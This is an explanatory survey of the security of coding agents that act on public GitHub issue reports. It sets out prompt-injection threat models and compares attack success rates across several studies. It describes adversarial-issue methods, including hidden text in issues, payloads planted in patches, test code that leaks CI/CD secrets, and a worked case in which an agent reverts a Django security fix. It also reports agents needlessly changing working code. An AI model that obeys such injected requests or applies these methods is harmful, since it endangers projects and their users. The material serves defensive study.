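# Security of coding agents that act on user-submitted issue reports

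## How does a bug report become a code change, and who can write one?

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to open files, edit code and run commands until it reports the task as finished. Software projects use coding agents to fix bugs. The task often arrives as an issue report, which is a description of a fault or missing feature that somebody has posted on the project's tracker in ordinary language. Researchers use the term automated program repair (APR) for software that produces a code change for a reported bug, and APR systems are increasingly coding agents.

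On a public project almost anyone can post an issue. A stranger's text can therefore reach a coding agent that has permission to change the project's code and, in some set-ups, to read its passwords and access tokens. The harm a hostile author can do depends on how the project normally handles reports.

### From report to merged code

Suppose a user of a date-handling library finds that it crashes on an empty string. She opens an issue on GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, and names the crash in the title. In the body, she describes the crash and includes a five-line script that triggers it, along with the traceback, which is the list of function calls under way when the program failed. She also says that she expected an empty string to return an empty list. Issues typically contain a description of the problem, steps to reproduce it, and the behaviour the reporter wants, according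 to *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025).

A maintainer (someone with the right to change the project's code) or a bot then labels the report, looks for duplicates and decides whether anyone should work on it. *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (Przymus, Happe and Cito, 2026) describes a repair pipeline that may have two automatic filters at this point. One screens the text for malicious content, and the other uses a language model to judge whether the report is suitable for automated repair.

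An accepted report goes to the agent, which first tries to reproduce the bug. It runs the user's script, often in a container (an isolated copy of the project's environment), and checks for the crash. The traceback includes a file name and line number, so the agent opens that file, searches for other code that calls the same function, and writes a patch. The patch for the empty string may be two lines long.

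The project then tests the patch, commonly with a CI/CD system (continuous integration and continuous deployment), which runs automated jobs to build, test and release the code. On GitHub, a workflow file in the repository defines each job and specifies the event that starts it, such as the opening of an issue or a pull request (a proposed change that others can inspect and discuss). Some workflows have access to secrets, such as the credential needed to publish a release. If the patch passes, the agent submits it as a pull request. A maintainer reviews it, perhaps with help from a second language model and from static analysis, which checks code for known dangerous patterns without running it. Someone then merges the patch into the main branch, and the library's users receive it in the next release.

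The review is not always thorough. Chen and colleagues cite projects whose bots merge a pull request as soon as its tests pass, and earlier research on maintainers who approve changes with minimal review when time is short. A large volume of issues also makes thorough review harder. The numerical library numpy has more than 2,000 issues, and Chen and colleagues think it could hardly check its changes promptly without automation.

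### The loop inside the agent

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, break the agent's work into a cycle:

1. The harness, which is the software around the model, sends the model a sequence of text. At the start this holds the task description and a list of the available tools.
2. The harness searches the model's reply for tool calls, which the model writes in a structured format, and for a sign that the task is complete.
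3. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness carries it out, in some configurations only after asking the user for permission.
4. If the task is not complete, the harness adds the reply and the tool's results to the sequence and returns to the first step.

The model only produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions such as file edits. The harness's settings therefore determine which actions a given piece of text can cause. A cautious developer may approve each shell command by hand, but the harness can also be set to accept everything. The sequence of text that the model processes grows with every turn, often to tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments), and the user's issue normally stays in it while the agent searches, edits and tests.

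### The issue as evidence and as specification

The user's script and traceback are factual claims about how the program behaves, some of which the agent can check by running the code. Her sentence about the empty list is a specification. The existing code doesn't determine whether an empty string should produce an empty list, an error message or today's date, so the user makes that choice and the agent implements it. Chen and colleagues treat the traceback, the stated requirement and the reproduction code as the main signals that guide where an agent looks and what it writes.

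Older repair systems used tests as their specification. GenProg, which Westley Weimer and colleagues introduced in 2009, needed a test suite with at least one failing test. It mutated the program until it found a variant that passed every test. The search did not use the wording of the bug report, so misleading the tool required changing the tests, which an outsider normally cannot do.

Tests still matter for coding agents, but mostly as a check afterwards. SWE-bench, the usual benchmark in this field, gives an agent a real GitHub issue and the matching repository. It then applies the agent's patch, runs the project's tests, and counts the patch as correct if they pass. The agent does not see the tests used to grade its patch, so it has to work out the goal from the code and what the reporter wrote.

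### Three ways to deploy an agent

Some projects use an agent only for triage. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes bots that label, deduplicate, classify or prioritise new issues, typically in a workflow that starts automatically when an issue opens, so no one needs to read the text first. These bots may be able to do more than triage requires. Agents on GitHub commonly hold an access token for the platform, and some triage bots can also run shell commands.

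Other agents turn issues into pull requests. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent starts when somebody assigns an issue to it. According to GitHub's documentation, the agent then receives the issue's title, description and any comments already posted, plus any extra guidance the assigner types in. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* describes the next steps: the agent creates a new branch, opens a draft pull request, pushes its changes there and requests a review when it finishes. By default, the project's workflows do not run on that pull request until a person approves them, because workflows can have access to secrets.

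Only someone with write access to a repository can direct the agent to work in it, but they can assign the agent an issue written by someone without that access. A maintainer who does this passes that person's words to the agent under her own authority.

GitHub also lets projects start the agent without anyone pressing a button. GitHub's *About Copilot automations* describes a feature that can start the agent when someone opens an issue. Since August 2026, a comment can also start it, according to GitHub's *Trigger Copilot automations with comments* (2026). Automations work only in private and internal repositories, and by default they ignore events from users without write access, though a project can switch that default off. A project that builds another vendor's agent into its own workflow sets its own rules, and Nakibly and Babo note that many agents on GitHub respond to events that any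 account can trigger.

In the remaining arrangement, a developer gives an issue to an agent in her own editor. Unlike the cloud agent, this one needs the developer's active participation, according to Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development*. She may paste the issue in, or the agent may fetch it through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. The agent often runs on her own machine, where it can reach her files and credentials. The main safeguard is her attention to what the agent does, and this safeguard weakens once she lets the harness accept every action.

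### How widely projects use them

Agents started more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), as covered by the Japanese technology site @IT in *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*. That comes to 110 million pull requests in one month. Developers merged 90% of agent-started pull requests within two weeks, compared with about 86% of those with no detected agent involvement. In February, the merge rate for agent-started pull requests was 83%, slightly below the rate for the others.

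Strangers probably cannot reach most of this activity. Nakibly and Babo collected every public issue and pull request created on GitHub from June to September 2026, about 95 million in total. If both counts are right, most agent-started pull requests must be in private repositories, where outsiders cannot file issues.

For established projects with a public presence, a better measure is the traces agents leave, such as configuration files and co-author lines in the change history. Robbes and colleagues looked for these in 128,018 GitHub projects and in February 2026 estimated that 22–29% had adopted a coding agent. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports a repeat of the count in early April, when the share had risen to 26–33%. Among 12,794 newer projects, all begun after late August 2025 and already of some size,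 it was 72–76%. Developers can turn the traces off, so these numbers may be too low. A trace also shows only that somebody used an agent, perhaps for work that no outsider had asked for. None of these counts measures how many patches begin with an outsider's report, which is the number that matters most here.

### What an outsider controls

Someone with no standing in a public project can still supply a good deal of what an agent reads:

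- The title and body of an issue. The body can include text that GitHub does not display, such as HTML comments and invisible Unicode characters, while most agents receive the raw text in full. Hidden text is no sign of malice in itself. Nakibly and Babo found it in 3.4% of 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, and most of it was notes to human editors, disabled text or markers for software tools.
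- Comments, including comments under an issue that a trusted maintainer wrote.
- Later edits. The author of an issue can rewrite it after a maintainer has read it. Copilot cloud agent does not receive comments that arrive after the assignment, but an edit made between the maintainer's reading and her click would reach it.
- Reproduction code, which the agent may execute.
- Error traces. These are only the reporter's word for what happened on her machine. Honest traces differ from one computer to another, so a trace that the agent cannot match exactly gives little ground for suspicion.
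- Links. An agent with a web-browsing tool may follow them to pages that the outsider also controls and can change at any time.

The outsider cannot directly change the repository's code, its tests, its workflow files, the model or the harness. On a public project, though, she can read most of these, including the workflow file that lists the triage bot's tools. She could also propose a code change in a pull request, but maintainers are likely to inspect code from an unknown contributor. Przymus and colleagues argue that malicious bug reports are easier to mass-produce, face less scrutiny and can be sent to many projects at once.

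Nakibly and Babo compare issues with README files, the introductory pages of a repository. Maintainers write the README, and visitors' agents read it. Issues are written by outsiders and read by the maintainers' own agents, which run with the maintainers' privileges.

GitHub requires an account to post, but this keeps out few people. More than 225 million developers have one, and an attacker does not have to use their real name. Przymus and colleagues cite studies of marketplaces that sell fake identities for use on platforms such as GitHub, so an account is weak evidence of who wrote a report.

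### Why a model cannot reliably separate data from instructions

In an indirect prompt injection, a model follows instructions that an attacker has left in material an agent will read, rather than given to the model in a conversation. An issue tracker is a convenient place to leave them.

The weakness comes from the way a harness assembles the model's input. The developer's instructions, the list of tools, the issue, the contents of opened files and the output of commands all end up in one stream of tokens, and nothing in the model reliably separates instructions it should obey from text it should only consider. With a database, a program can send the command and the user's input separately, so the database treats the input as data whatever it contains. A harness can mark where an issue begins and ends, and developers can train a model to discount commands between the marks. But the marks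 are tokens too, and the model's learned tendency to discount those commands sometimes fails. When it fails in an agent, the model may issue a command that the harness then runs, whereas a plain chatbot would only give a bad answer.

Program repair makes the separation harder still, because the agent is supposed to do part of what the issue asks. If a stranger writes that an empty string should give an empty list, the agent has to follow that instruction to fix the bug. If the stranger also asks it to print the workflow's access token, in the same field and the same language, the agent should refuse. Telling the two requests apart takes judgement about what a bug report may properly ask for. An attacker can stay within those bounds by describing an insecure change as the expected behaviour, without including any stray command.

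## What do researchers assume about the attacker, and what do they count as success?

An insecure request can look ordinary in a bug report, so several teams have written reports containing such requests and counted how often an agent complied. Such a report is an adversarial issue, meaning that its author wants the agent to produce a harmful patch or take a harmful action. The count depends on how much each team assumes the attacker knows about the agent, how many times she may try, whether the bug she reports exists, and what the agent must do for an attempt to count. Security researchers call the assumptions about the attacker a threat model. The main result is usually the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that meet a team's own definition of success, so two teams can report very different rates for the same behaviour.

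### Assets and threats

Przymus and colleagues have the broadest threat model. They list three things a project needs to protect: its source code, its CI/CD environment, and the computing power and reviewer time that repairs use. The attacker submits reports through the public issue form and can use a language model to write convincing ones in bulk. Reading the project's code helps her but isn't necessary. Przymus and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the coding agent's model.

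Researchers sort the threats with STRIDE, a checklist that Microsoft engineers devised in 1999. Its letters stand for six ways to harm a system.

| STRIDE category | General meaning | Form it takes in automated repair |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone else | Set aside |
| Tampering | Changing something without permission | The repair system inserts faulty or malicious code |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can then prove | Set aside |
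| Information disclosure | Exposing private data | Code that runs during testing leaks secrets |
| Denial of service | Making a system unusable | Reports overload the repair system and the reviewers |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | The attacker gains rights through the CI/CD system or the inserted code |

Przymus and colleagues consider spoofing and repudiation less relevant where anyone may report a bug. For spoofing, this is reasonable if the project treats all reporters alike, because an attacker then has no reason to pose as someone else. It is less reasonable if the harness checks who wrote the report, as GitHub's automations do by default, because an attacker could pass that check with a stolen account. Leaving out repudiation is harder to understand, since they name poor logging as a risk and recommend recording which issue led to each patch.

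The researchers count wasted effort as a harm, so an attack can succeed without introducing a security weakness. In one of their tests, an issue report leads the agent to add a file that spells out the digits of pi in English. They count this as a success because it shows that an outsider can control what the agent writes.

### Attackers who want a weakness in the code

Three other teams narrow the attacker's goal to a functionally correct but vulnerable patch, which fixes the reported bug and passes the tests but adds a security weakness. All three start with real bugs from SWE-bench and work a payload into the report. The payload is the weakness the attacker wants in the code, such as a function that runs outside text as a system command. All three assume a black box, meaning that the attacker cannot see inside the model or the harness, but they differ on what else she can do.

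Peng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *When "Correct" Is Not Safe*, allow the attacker a single attempt. She adds a few lines of advice to an issue, in the tone of a helpful developer, and cannot revise them. One reason for this limit is stealth, since a string of similar issues might attract attention. The limit also lets the study include users who mean no harm but copy text from a contaminated tutorial or forum answer into an issue without noticing the harmful advice in it. The agent receives the same words in both cases, so one experiment covers both.

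Even if a project lets agents read only trusted people's issues, a trusted person can carelessly copy harmful text into one. Peng and colleagues do not estimate how often this happens. An attacker would first have to plant the text where developers will find it, and a user would then have to copy it into an issue with the harmful advice intact.

Chen and colleagues let the attacker submit an issue, look at the resulting patch and revise the issue, for up to ten rounds. A helper model makes the revisions, using feedback on whether the patch contains the payload and whether other code calls it. They also assume that the project merges patches automatically once the tests pass, or that its reviewer is careless.

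In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker does not know which agent the project uses. The researchers, two of whom also worked on the ten-round study, therefore use a model to write one fixed text for each pairing of a bug with a payload, and give that text to every agent they test. With 150 bugs and five kinds of weakness, that makes 750 texts. They first try each text on a stand-in agent and keep it only if the stand-in inserts the payload and connects it to the repaired code. Otherwise, the model gets feedback and tries again.

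### Attackers who want the machine

An attacker may want the agent's access rather than influence over its patch. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, consider an outside GitHub user, or a contributor with few rights, who wants to steer an agent running inside one of the project's workflows. The attacker works only through issues, pull requests and comments, and targets whatever the agent can reach on the machine that runs the job, including its tools, its GitHub permissions and any credentials.

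Wang and colleagues assume that GitHub, the machine, the model's provider and the maintainers' accounts have not been compromised. If the agent runs in a sandbox (a restricted environment), they take its limits as given and exclude attacks that escape it. They consider only the harm the agent can do with the permissions the project has given it.

These researchers count vulnerable workflows, while the other teams count patches. A workflow is vulnerable if a stranger's text reaches the agent and can then influence either the agent's actions or a later script that uses the agent's answer. Flaws that meet this definition vary widely in severity. One example is a workflow in the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where a script applies whatever labels the agent picks for a new issue. An attacker who controls only those labels can do little damage, but the same kind of flaw could be disastrous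 in a workflow that holds a publishing credential. The number of exploitable workflows is therefore a better measure of how common the flaw is than of how much harm it could do.

### The threat models compared

| Study | Attacker's knowledge | Tries | Is the reported bug real? | What counts as success | Review assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Przymus and colleagues | Project's code, helpful but not required | One report per attack, from patterns developed on one project | No; the report invents a fault or calls a security fix a bug | Two experts judge that the patch meets the attack's goal; the tests may fail | Filters, tests, static analysis and AI review, tested separately; people read the warnings |
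| Peng and colleagues | Black box | One | Yes | Bug fixed, all tests pass, chosen weakness present | Tests |
| Chen and colleagues | Black box, but sees the agent's patches | Up to ten rounds | Yes | Weakness present and other code calls it; a separate rate covers correct patches only | Automatic merging or a careless reviewer |
| Trad and colleagues | Public code; does not know the agent | One fixed text for every agent, after rehearsal on a stand-in | Yes | Payload present and connected to the repair, all tests pass | Tests, possibly followed by further review |
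| Wang and colleagues | Outsider or contributor with few rights | No set number | Does not matter | Outsider's text can influence the agent or a later script | None needed before the agent acts |

### A dangerous function that nothing calls

To test these definitions, suppose an attacker reports that the date-handling library crashes on an empty string, and adds a request of her own to the report. The agent's patch fixes the crash and passes every test. It also adds a function that runs any text it receives as a system command, but nothing in the program calls that function.

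Researchers disagree about whether an attack succeeds when the patch contains a weakness in code that the program never reaches. By Peng and colleagues' wording it does, because the patch resolves the issue, passes the tests and contains the weakness. They do not ask whether anything calls the weak code. Chen and colleagues would class the patch as benign because they regard unreachable code as harmless. Trad and colleagues also rule it out, stating that an unused helper function is not enough.

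The other two studies are harder to apply. Przymus and colleagues have a security researcher and a penetration tester (someone who attacks systems with the owner's permission) judge whether an attack succeeded. Their injection attacks aim to get the attacker's logic into the code, and this patch does that, so the experts might well count it as a success. For Wang and colleagues, the function itself hardly matters. If a stranger's issue can make a workflow's agent write it, the stranger has influenced the agent, which makes the workflow vulnerable.

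Two small changes to the example separate the four patch studies further:

| Study | Nothing calls the function; tests pass | The repaired code calls it; tests pass | The repaired code calls it; tests fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Przymus and colleagues | Up to the experts | Success | Success |
| Peng and colleagues | Success | Success | Failure |
| Chen and colleagues | Failure | Success | Success in the overall rate; left out of the rate for correct patches |
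| Trad and colleagues | Failure | Success | Failure, though it counts towards a separate injection rate |

The distinction in the last column affects results. Of the 51 patches in the experiment by Przymus and colleagues, 12 failed the project's tests and only five missed the attacker's goal. A working test suite would therefore have flagged at least seven of the patches they counted as successes.

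A function that nothing calls is mostly harmless to the program as it stands. But a library's users may call functions that the library itself never uses. An attacker could also file a second issue later, asking the agent to use the existing function. Przymus and colleagues mention that attackers may split an attack into stages in this way. Under a definition of success that requires a call, the first stage counts as a failure.

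Requiring a call does not prove that an attacker could exploit the weakness either. Chen and colleagues tested this by running patches with inputs meant to trigger the payload. With the agent mini-SWE-agent and the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 77% of patches met their main definition of success, but the trigger worked in only 13%. They tried a limited set of inputs, so 13% is a minimum. Trad and colleagues also ran patches to confirm that the payload could be triggered. Their payloads take the attacker's input from environment variables, which are settings a program reads from the machine it runs on. Someone who can set these on a company's server usually has some access to it already, so a payload that works in tests may be of little use to a complete outsider.

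Whether an attack counts as a success also depends on the tool used to detect weaknesses. Chen and colleagues rely on Bandit, a static analysis program for Python. When Trad and colleagues ran Bandit on their successful patches, it flagged only 10.4–13.2% of them. Most of those patches would presumably not have counted as successes in the earlier study, even though they contained the payload and the program called it.

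Some weaknesses also appear without any attacker. In one test by Peng and colleagues, where the payload was a request to write sensitive data to a log, the measured success rate with the model Qwen3-Coder was 19.0% under attack and 9.5% on the untouched issues, so only the difference can be attributed to the attacker.

### A share of what?

Even teams that agree on what a successful patch looks like may divide by different totals. Chen and colleagues' highest figure, 91% for mini-SWE-agent with Gemini 2.0 Flash, is the share of *correct* patches that contained the payload. The agent produced a correct patch for only 11% of the bugs. Trad and colleagues divide by all attempts, so under their definition the same result would be an ASR of roughly 10%. With Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model that fixed 48% of the bugs, the rate would fall from 78% to about 37%.

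Both ways of counting are valid. A maintainer who looks only at patches that pass the tests wants to know how many of those are dangerous, while an attacker deciding whether to try cares about the share of attempts that work.

### Would anybody merge the patch?

Chen and colleagues cite research from 2021 and 2022 as evidence of automatic merging and careless review. Coding agents were not yet widely used then, so this research cannot show how maintainers treat agents' patches now. The high merge rate for agent-started pull requests doesn't show this either, because it doesn't measure how closely anyone read them.

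Chen and colleagues also argue that patches are too long to review properly, with an average of 764 lines and a maximum of 19,702. But a maintainer can reject a patch without understanding every line, because several hundred lines of changes for a small bug are a reason to send it back. In a two-line fix, an extra function that runs system commands would be easy to spot.

Some evidence suggests that attentive people would stop many of these attacks. Przymus and colleagues had a developer and a security specialist read all their adversarial issues. The reports seemed plausible at first glance, but the two readers thought a closer look would expose most of them. Pointless refactoring requests and reports that asked the project to undo a past security fix were harder to spot. The readers were experts examining a set of attacks, so a busy maintainer would probably do worse.

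None of the four patch studies measured whether maintainers of a live project would accept the patches. Their success rates are best read as the chance that a harmful patch reaches review, and Przymus and colleagues' rate does not require the patch to pass the tests. Few large projects probably merge patches fully automatically, although small ones with a single tired maintainer may come close.

Attacks on the machine don't require a merge, because a hijacked agent does its damage while it is still working. One group of attacks by Przymus and colleagues doesn't require a merge either, because the patch contains test code that leaks secrets as soon as the project's CI/CD system runs it.

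### Why file an issue instead of a pull request?

An attacker who wants bad code in a project can submit it herself or file an issue report that gets an agent to write it. Submitting it herself gives her control of every line, whereas an agent may refuse her request or carry it out badly. Przymus and colleagues argue that reports are cheap and attract less scrutiny than submitted code. Theirs cost about 0.03 cents each to generate, using a small model that runs on a home computer.

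Low cost is a weak argument for attacking through an issue instead of a pull request, because a language model can write a malicious pull request cheaply too. The argument about scrutiny is better. When a pull request comes from an unknown account, the reviewer has reason to ask who wrote it and why. When the agent writes the patch, the stranger's name is on the issue, and the code comes from a tool the maintainers chose. They would plausibly read it with less suspicion, but none of these teams tested this by submitting the same weakness both ways.

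An issue has a clearer advantage over a pull request for an attacker who wants secrets. By default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets from workflows triggered by a pull request from an outsider's fork, but a workflow triggered by an outsider's issue runs in the project's own context and can use its secrets. The attacker also doesn't need to write working code.

### Help that a real attacker would not have

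In each project, Trad and colleagues chose one function to which the agent should attach the payload. They picked the function with the most changed lines in the known correct fix. They could do this because SWE-bench consists of old bugs with public fixes, but an attacker who reports an unfixed bug has no such fix to consult.

Neither the model that wrote the adversarial issues nor the agents under attack ever saw the fix, as the researchers point out. But the writing model was given the name of the function that needed fixing, which is much of the useful information, because a payload attached to that function is in code the agent must edit anyway. If the attacker guessed the wrong function, the agent would have to make an unrelated change elsewhere in the project, which it might skip and a reviewer might notice.

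Chen and colleagues show that an attacker can choose a target without having the fix. They take the functions named in the report's traceback, run the program on the faulty input to see which of them receive text, and ask a model to rank those that do. The choice of target seems to matter a great deal. When they removed the first of the attack's three modules, the success rate fell from 77% to 1%. The results identify the modules only by number, but if the numbers follow the order of the steps, the first module is the one that picks the target.

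Knowledge of the fix therefore probably raises the success rates that Trad and colleagues report, though nobody has measured by how much. Repeating their experiment with targets taken from the traceback would check this. The attacker would still have trouble with bugs that have no traceback.

The attacker would also need a suitable open bug. She cannot rewrite somebody else's issue, so she would have to comment on it, file a duplicate or find a new bug herself. The three studies that use real bugs start with an existing report and leave out this work.

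SWE-bench makes the attacker's task harder in one respect than it would be in practice, because it grades each patch partly with tests that developers wrote for the original fix. On a live project with an unfixed bug, those tests do not exist yet, so a patch that carries the payload and only seems to fix the bug could pass.

Chen and colleagues' study allows the attacker ten rounds of revision, which is more realistic than it appears. The attacker can test each version on a private copy of the project, whereas posting ten versions of an issue on a public tracker would be conspicuous. She then has to know or guess which agent the maintainers use, but she can often find this in a public workflow file. The rehearsal by Trad and colleagues is realistic for a patient attacker for the same reason. However, their success rates describe texts that had already worked once, so a first draft would probably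 do worse.

### When the repository itself is hostile

Related studies assume that the attacker controls the project's files. In *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can change any file after getting a malicious pull request accepted or taking over a contributor's account. The victim is a user who copies the repository and asks an agent to work on it. An attack succeeds when a secret that the researchers planted on the user's machine reaches their mock server. One of the tasks is to fix a bug from a real report, so the attack in that task comes from the code rather than the issue report.

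In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) automate such attacks. Their system looks for code that the agent is likely to run during a legitimate task, hides a payload there and revises the disguise when the agent notices it. They count an attack as successful only if the payload runs.

These rates are weak evidence about adversarial issues, because an outsider who can only post text has none of this access. They also depend heavily on what the user asks the agent to do. In the main experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the attack succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the user asked the agent to run the tests, but in 8.6% when the request was to fix a bug.

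One kind of attack can lead to the other. If a maintainer merges a patch that contains an outsider's hidden payload, everyone who later copies the project receives a poisoned repository.

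## What happens when the reported bug is invented?

An attacker who can't find a suitable open bug can make one up. Przymus and colleagues wrote 51 adversarial issues that either invent a fault or complain about code that works as intended. They gave the issues to SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. The agent produced a patch for every issue. Two experts judged that 46 of the patches, or 90%, did what the attacker wanted.

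The reports concern five Python projects: the web frameworks Django and Flask, the package installer pip, the web-request library requests, and the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The researchers worked on private copies, so no real maintainer received a fake report. They developed the attacks by hand on Django and then ran them automatically on all five projects. They limited the agent to $2 of model use per report.

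### How a model writes a complaint about a security fix

In one of the attacks, the attacker asks the agent to undo an old security fix. Known vulnerabilities usually have a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue, and the project's change history shows which lines the fix added. Deleting those lines brings the vulnerability back, so the attacker doesn't have to discover a weakness or write any code.

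The researchers' script takes the changes made by the fix and discards tests, documentation and anything unrelated. It then searches the project for similar files and earlier changes for context. The script then prompts Devstral, a 24-billion-parameter model that anyone can download, with all this material to write a short, untidy report in the voice of an annoyed developer. Devstral is told to blame the fix for breaking something, describe what used to work, and point to the lines that should be removed. It writes the report in a single pass. Because it runs on the attacker's own computer, the request doesn't pass through any provider's safety filter.

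Przymus and colleagues credit their high success rate to this project-specific detail, which helps the agent find the code to change. But they did not run the attacks without it, and they report that even a barely justified request to revert recent changes produced a patch, so the detail may do more to convince a human reader than to guide the agent.

### Undoing a fix in Django

Django's `strip_tags()` function removes HTML tags from text. According to Django's security notice for CVE-2025-32873, the function became slow on text with long runs of incomplete tags, so an attacker could slow down a website by submitting such text. Django rated the problem "moderate" and fixed it by making the function stop with an error when it finds an unusually large number of unclosed tags.

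The fix raises the error only if an opening tag is followed by at least 1,000 characters with no closing bracket and that stretch contains at least 50 opening brackets.

The adversarial issue names the CVE openly and puts the word "fixed" in scare quotes. It claims that any tag still open after 1,000 characters now causes an error, and that this breaks legitimate pages with long attributes. It lists the lines to delete and suggests, as a fallback, a setting to turn the check off. SWE-agent deleted the check, and none of the automated safeguards in this example stopped the patch.

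The complaint is false as written. A tag with one very long attribute normally contains a single opening bracket, so the fix ignores it. An agent that tested such a page would have seen no error.

A more careful attacker could close that gap by quoting an input with 50 opening brackets, which does cause the error because the fix is meant to reject it. Reproducing the error would then seem to confirm the report. The agent would have to find out why the check exists, and the CVE number in this report gave it an obvious place to start.

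### Results for the five tactics

| Tactic | What the patch is meant to do | Reports | Goal met | Failed the tests | More failures, within tolerance | No new failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant work | Add something unrelated to the project | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Deceptive noise | Make needless changes that look reasonable | 8 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| CI/CD attack | Add test code that leaks secrets or contacts an outside server | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
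| Injected logic | Add insecure code to the program itself | 14 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Reversed security fix | Remove an earlier repair | 14 | 13 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | | 51 | 46 | 12 | 4 | 35 |

In one place, the study's text lists eight reports for irrelevant work, but its results table lists five, and only five fits the total of 51.

The 90% figure combines outcomes of very different severity, from a nuisance such as a file of spelled-out digits to a leaked publishing credential that could compromise every user of a library. The agent met the attacker's goal in 33 of 38 cases (87%) for the three tactics that plant a vulnerability in the program or its test code.

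Deceptive noise reports ask for arbitrary refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) or for changes that leave unused imports behind. The attack succeeds if the project uses computing power and reviewer time on a pointless patch, so it nearly always works against an agent that produces a patch for every report.

Newer agents also make needless edits on request. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) asked Codex and Claude Code, running five models between them, to refactor 60 small Java programs that were already clean. A simulated user repeated the request for ten turns without saying what to change. The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns, although most of the measurable improvement in quality came in the first turn. An issue report normally makes its request only once, but the experiment still suggests that a deceptive-noise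 report doesn't need a detailed story to prompt an edit.

Injected logic had the lowest success rate, with 10 of 14 patches achieving the goal. For these attacks, the researchers chose the insecure code by hand, such as a snippet that exposes the machine's environment variables, and the model built a bug report around it. The lower rate may mean that adding dangerous code is harder than removing protective code, but with 14 reports in each group, the difference could be due to chance. The result is compatible with a true success rate of about 45% to 88%.

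### What happens if the patch has to pass the tests?

The 90% includes patches that broke the project's tests, because Przymus and colleagues treated the tests as a separate defence. Maintainers have more reason to care about harmful patches that also pass the tests.

The results table gives only totals for each tactic, so the number of successful attacks that also passed the tests can only be given as a range. Of the 38 patches meant to plant a vulnerability, 33 succeeded and 11 failed the tests. If all 11 failures were successful attacks, 22 successful attacks passed the tests. If the five patches that missed their goal were all among the failures, 27 did. Counting only attacks that passed the tests therefore lowers the success rate from 87% to between 58% and 71%.

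Most of that drop probably comes from the reversed security fixes. Half of those patches failed the tests, and another three caused extra failures, but few enough for the project to tolerate. A project that rejected every new failure would have accepted only three or four successful reversals out of 14. The patches probably failed because developers often add a test along with a security fix, and the test fails once the fix is gone. The researchers' script removed tests from the material it gave Devstral, so the model was unlikely to ask the agent to delete them too. An attacker could easily add that request, but it would make the report look more suspicious.

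Tests do not protect against the CI/CD attacks, because running them triggers the payload. None of the ten patches caused a new test failure. The experts judged that the code could leak secrets or run remote commands in a poorly isolated environment, so the damage would depend on what the test machine can access and whether the tests start without a person's approval.

### How far the 90% generalises

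The sample is small, and the reports are not independent because the researchers reused patterns they had developed on Django. They also ran the tools at default settings, under which the same report can produce a different patch on another run. The exact percentage matters less than the finding that one widely used agent complied readily in mid-2025.

The 90% figure also doesn't account for human review. Przymus and colleagues' two readers found three tactics easiest to detect: irrelevant work, CI/CD attacks and injected logic. These tactics were used in 29 of the 51 reports, and some of those 29 are more or less requests to send the project's environment variables to an outside server.

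The reversed security fixes are more worrying because they were harder to spot and do real damage. The agent carried out 13 of the 14, and six or seven of those did not fail the tests outright. The sample is small, but this is the attack a competent outsider would be most likely to choose.

All the results come from one agent and one model. Two later studies tested whether other models act on a bug that isn't there, using honest rather than malicious reports. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) took 200 real issues from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked part of SWE-bench, and applied the correct fix before the agent started, so the right response was to leave the code alone. Across five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, the agents changed working code in 35–65% of cases. Some did so even after finding that the bug was already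 fixed.

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran a smaller version of the experiment with ten bugs and four models, and found needless patches in 60–90% of runs. His count is stricter than that of Gloaguen and colleagues because it includes patches that change only tests or documentation, which they ignore.

These agents sometimes left the code alone, whereas SWE-agent produced a patch for all 51 adversarial issues. That does not prove that newer models are safer, because the two kinds of report differ. A stale report describes a fault that the agent can look for and fail to find, and the fix was usually in the project's history. In an adversarial issue about a security fix, the attacker cites a change that really happened and asks the agent to remove specific lines.

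Instructions make a large difference. Gloaguen and colleagues told the agents to reproduce the bug first and said they could leave the code alone if there was nothing to fix. The share of correct decisions to do nothing rose from 65.0% to 80.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 60.5% to 88.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. Asking only for reproduction did not help Claude Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. However, the full instruction also made both models more likely to leave half-fixed bugs unrepaired.

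This instruction would probably stop some reports of invented crashes. It would be less effective against a complaint about a security check, because the behaviour it describes can be real.

Newer models also still follow bad advice about where a fault lies. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added plausible but wrong suggestions written by a model, such as a mistaken cause or the wrong file to edit, to real SWE-bench Verified issues. The share of bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 fixed fell from 90.0% to 75.5%, and GPT 5.5's fell from 80.5% to 64.0%. Both models still fixed most of the bugs, so a confident misdiagnosis often fails to mislead them. But these issues still contained a real bug for the models to find, while an invented bug has no correct fix.

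### What would 1,000 reports cost?

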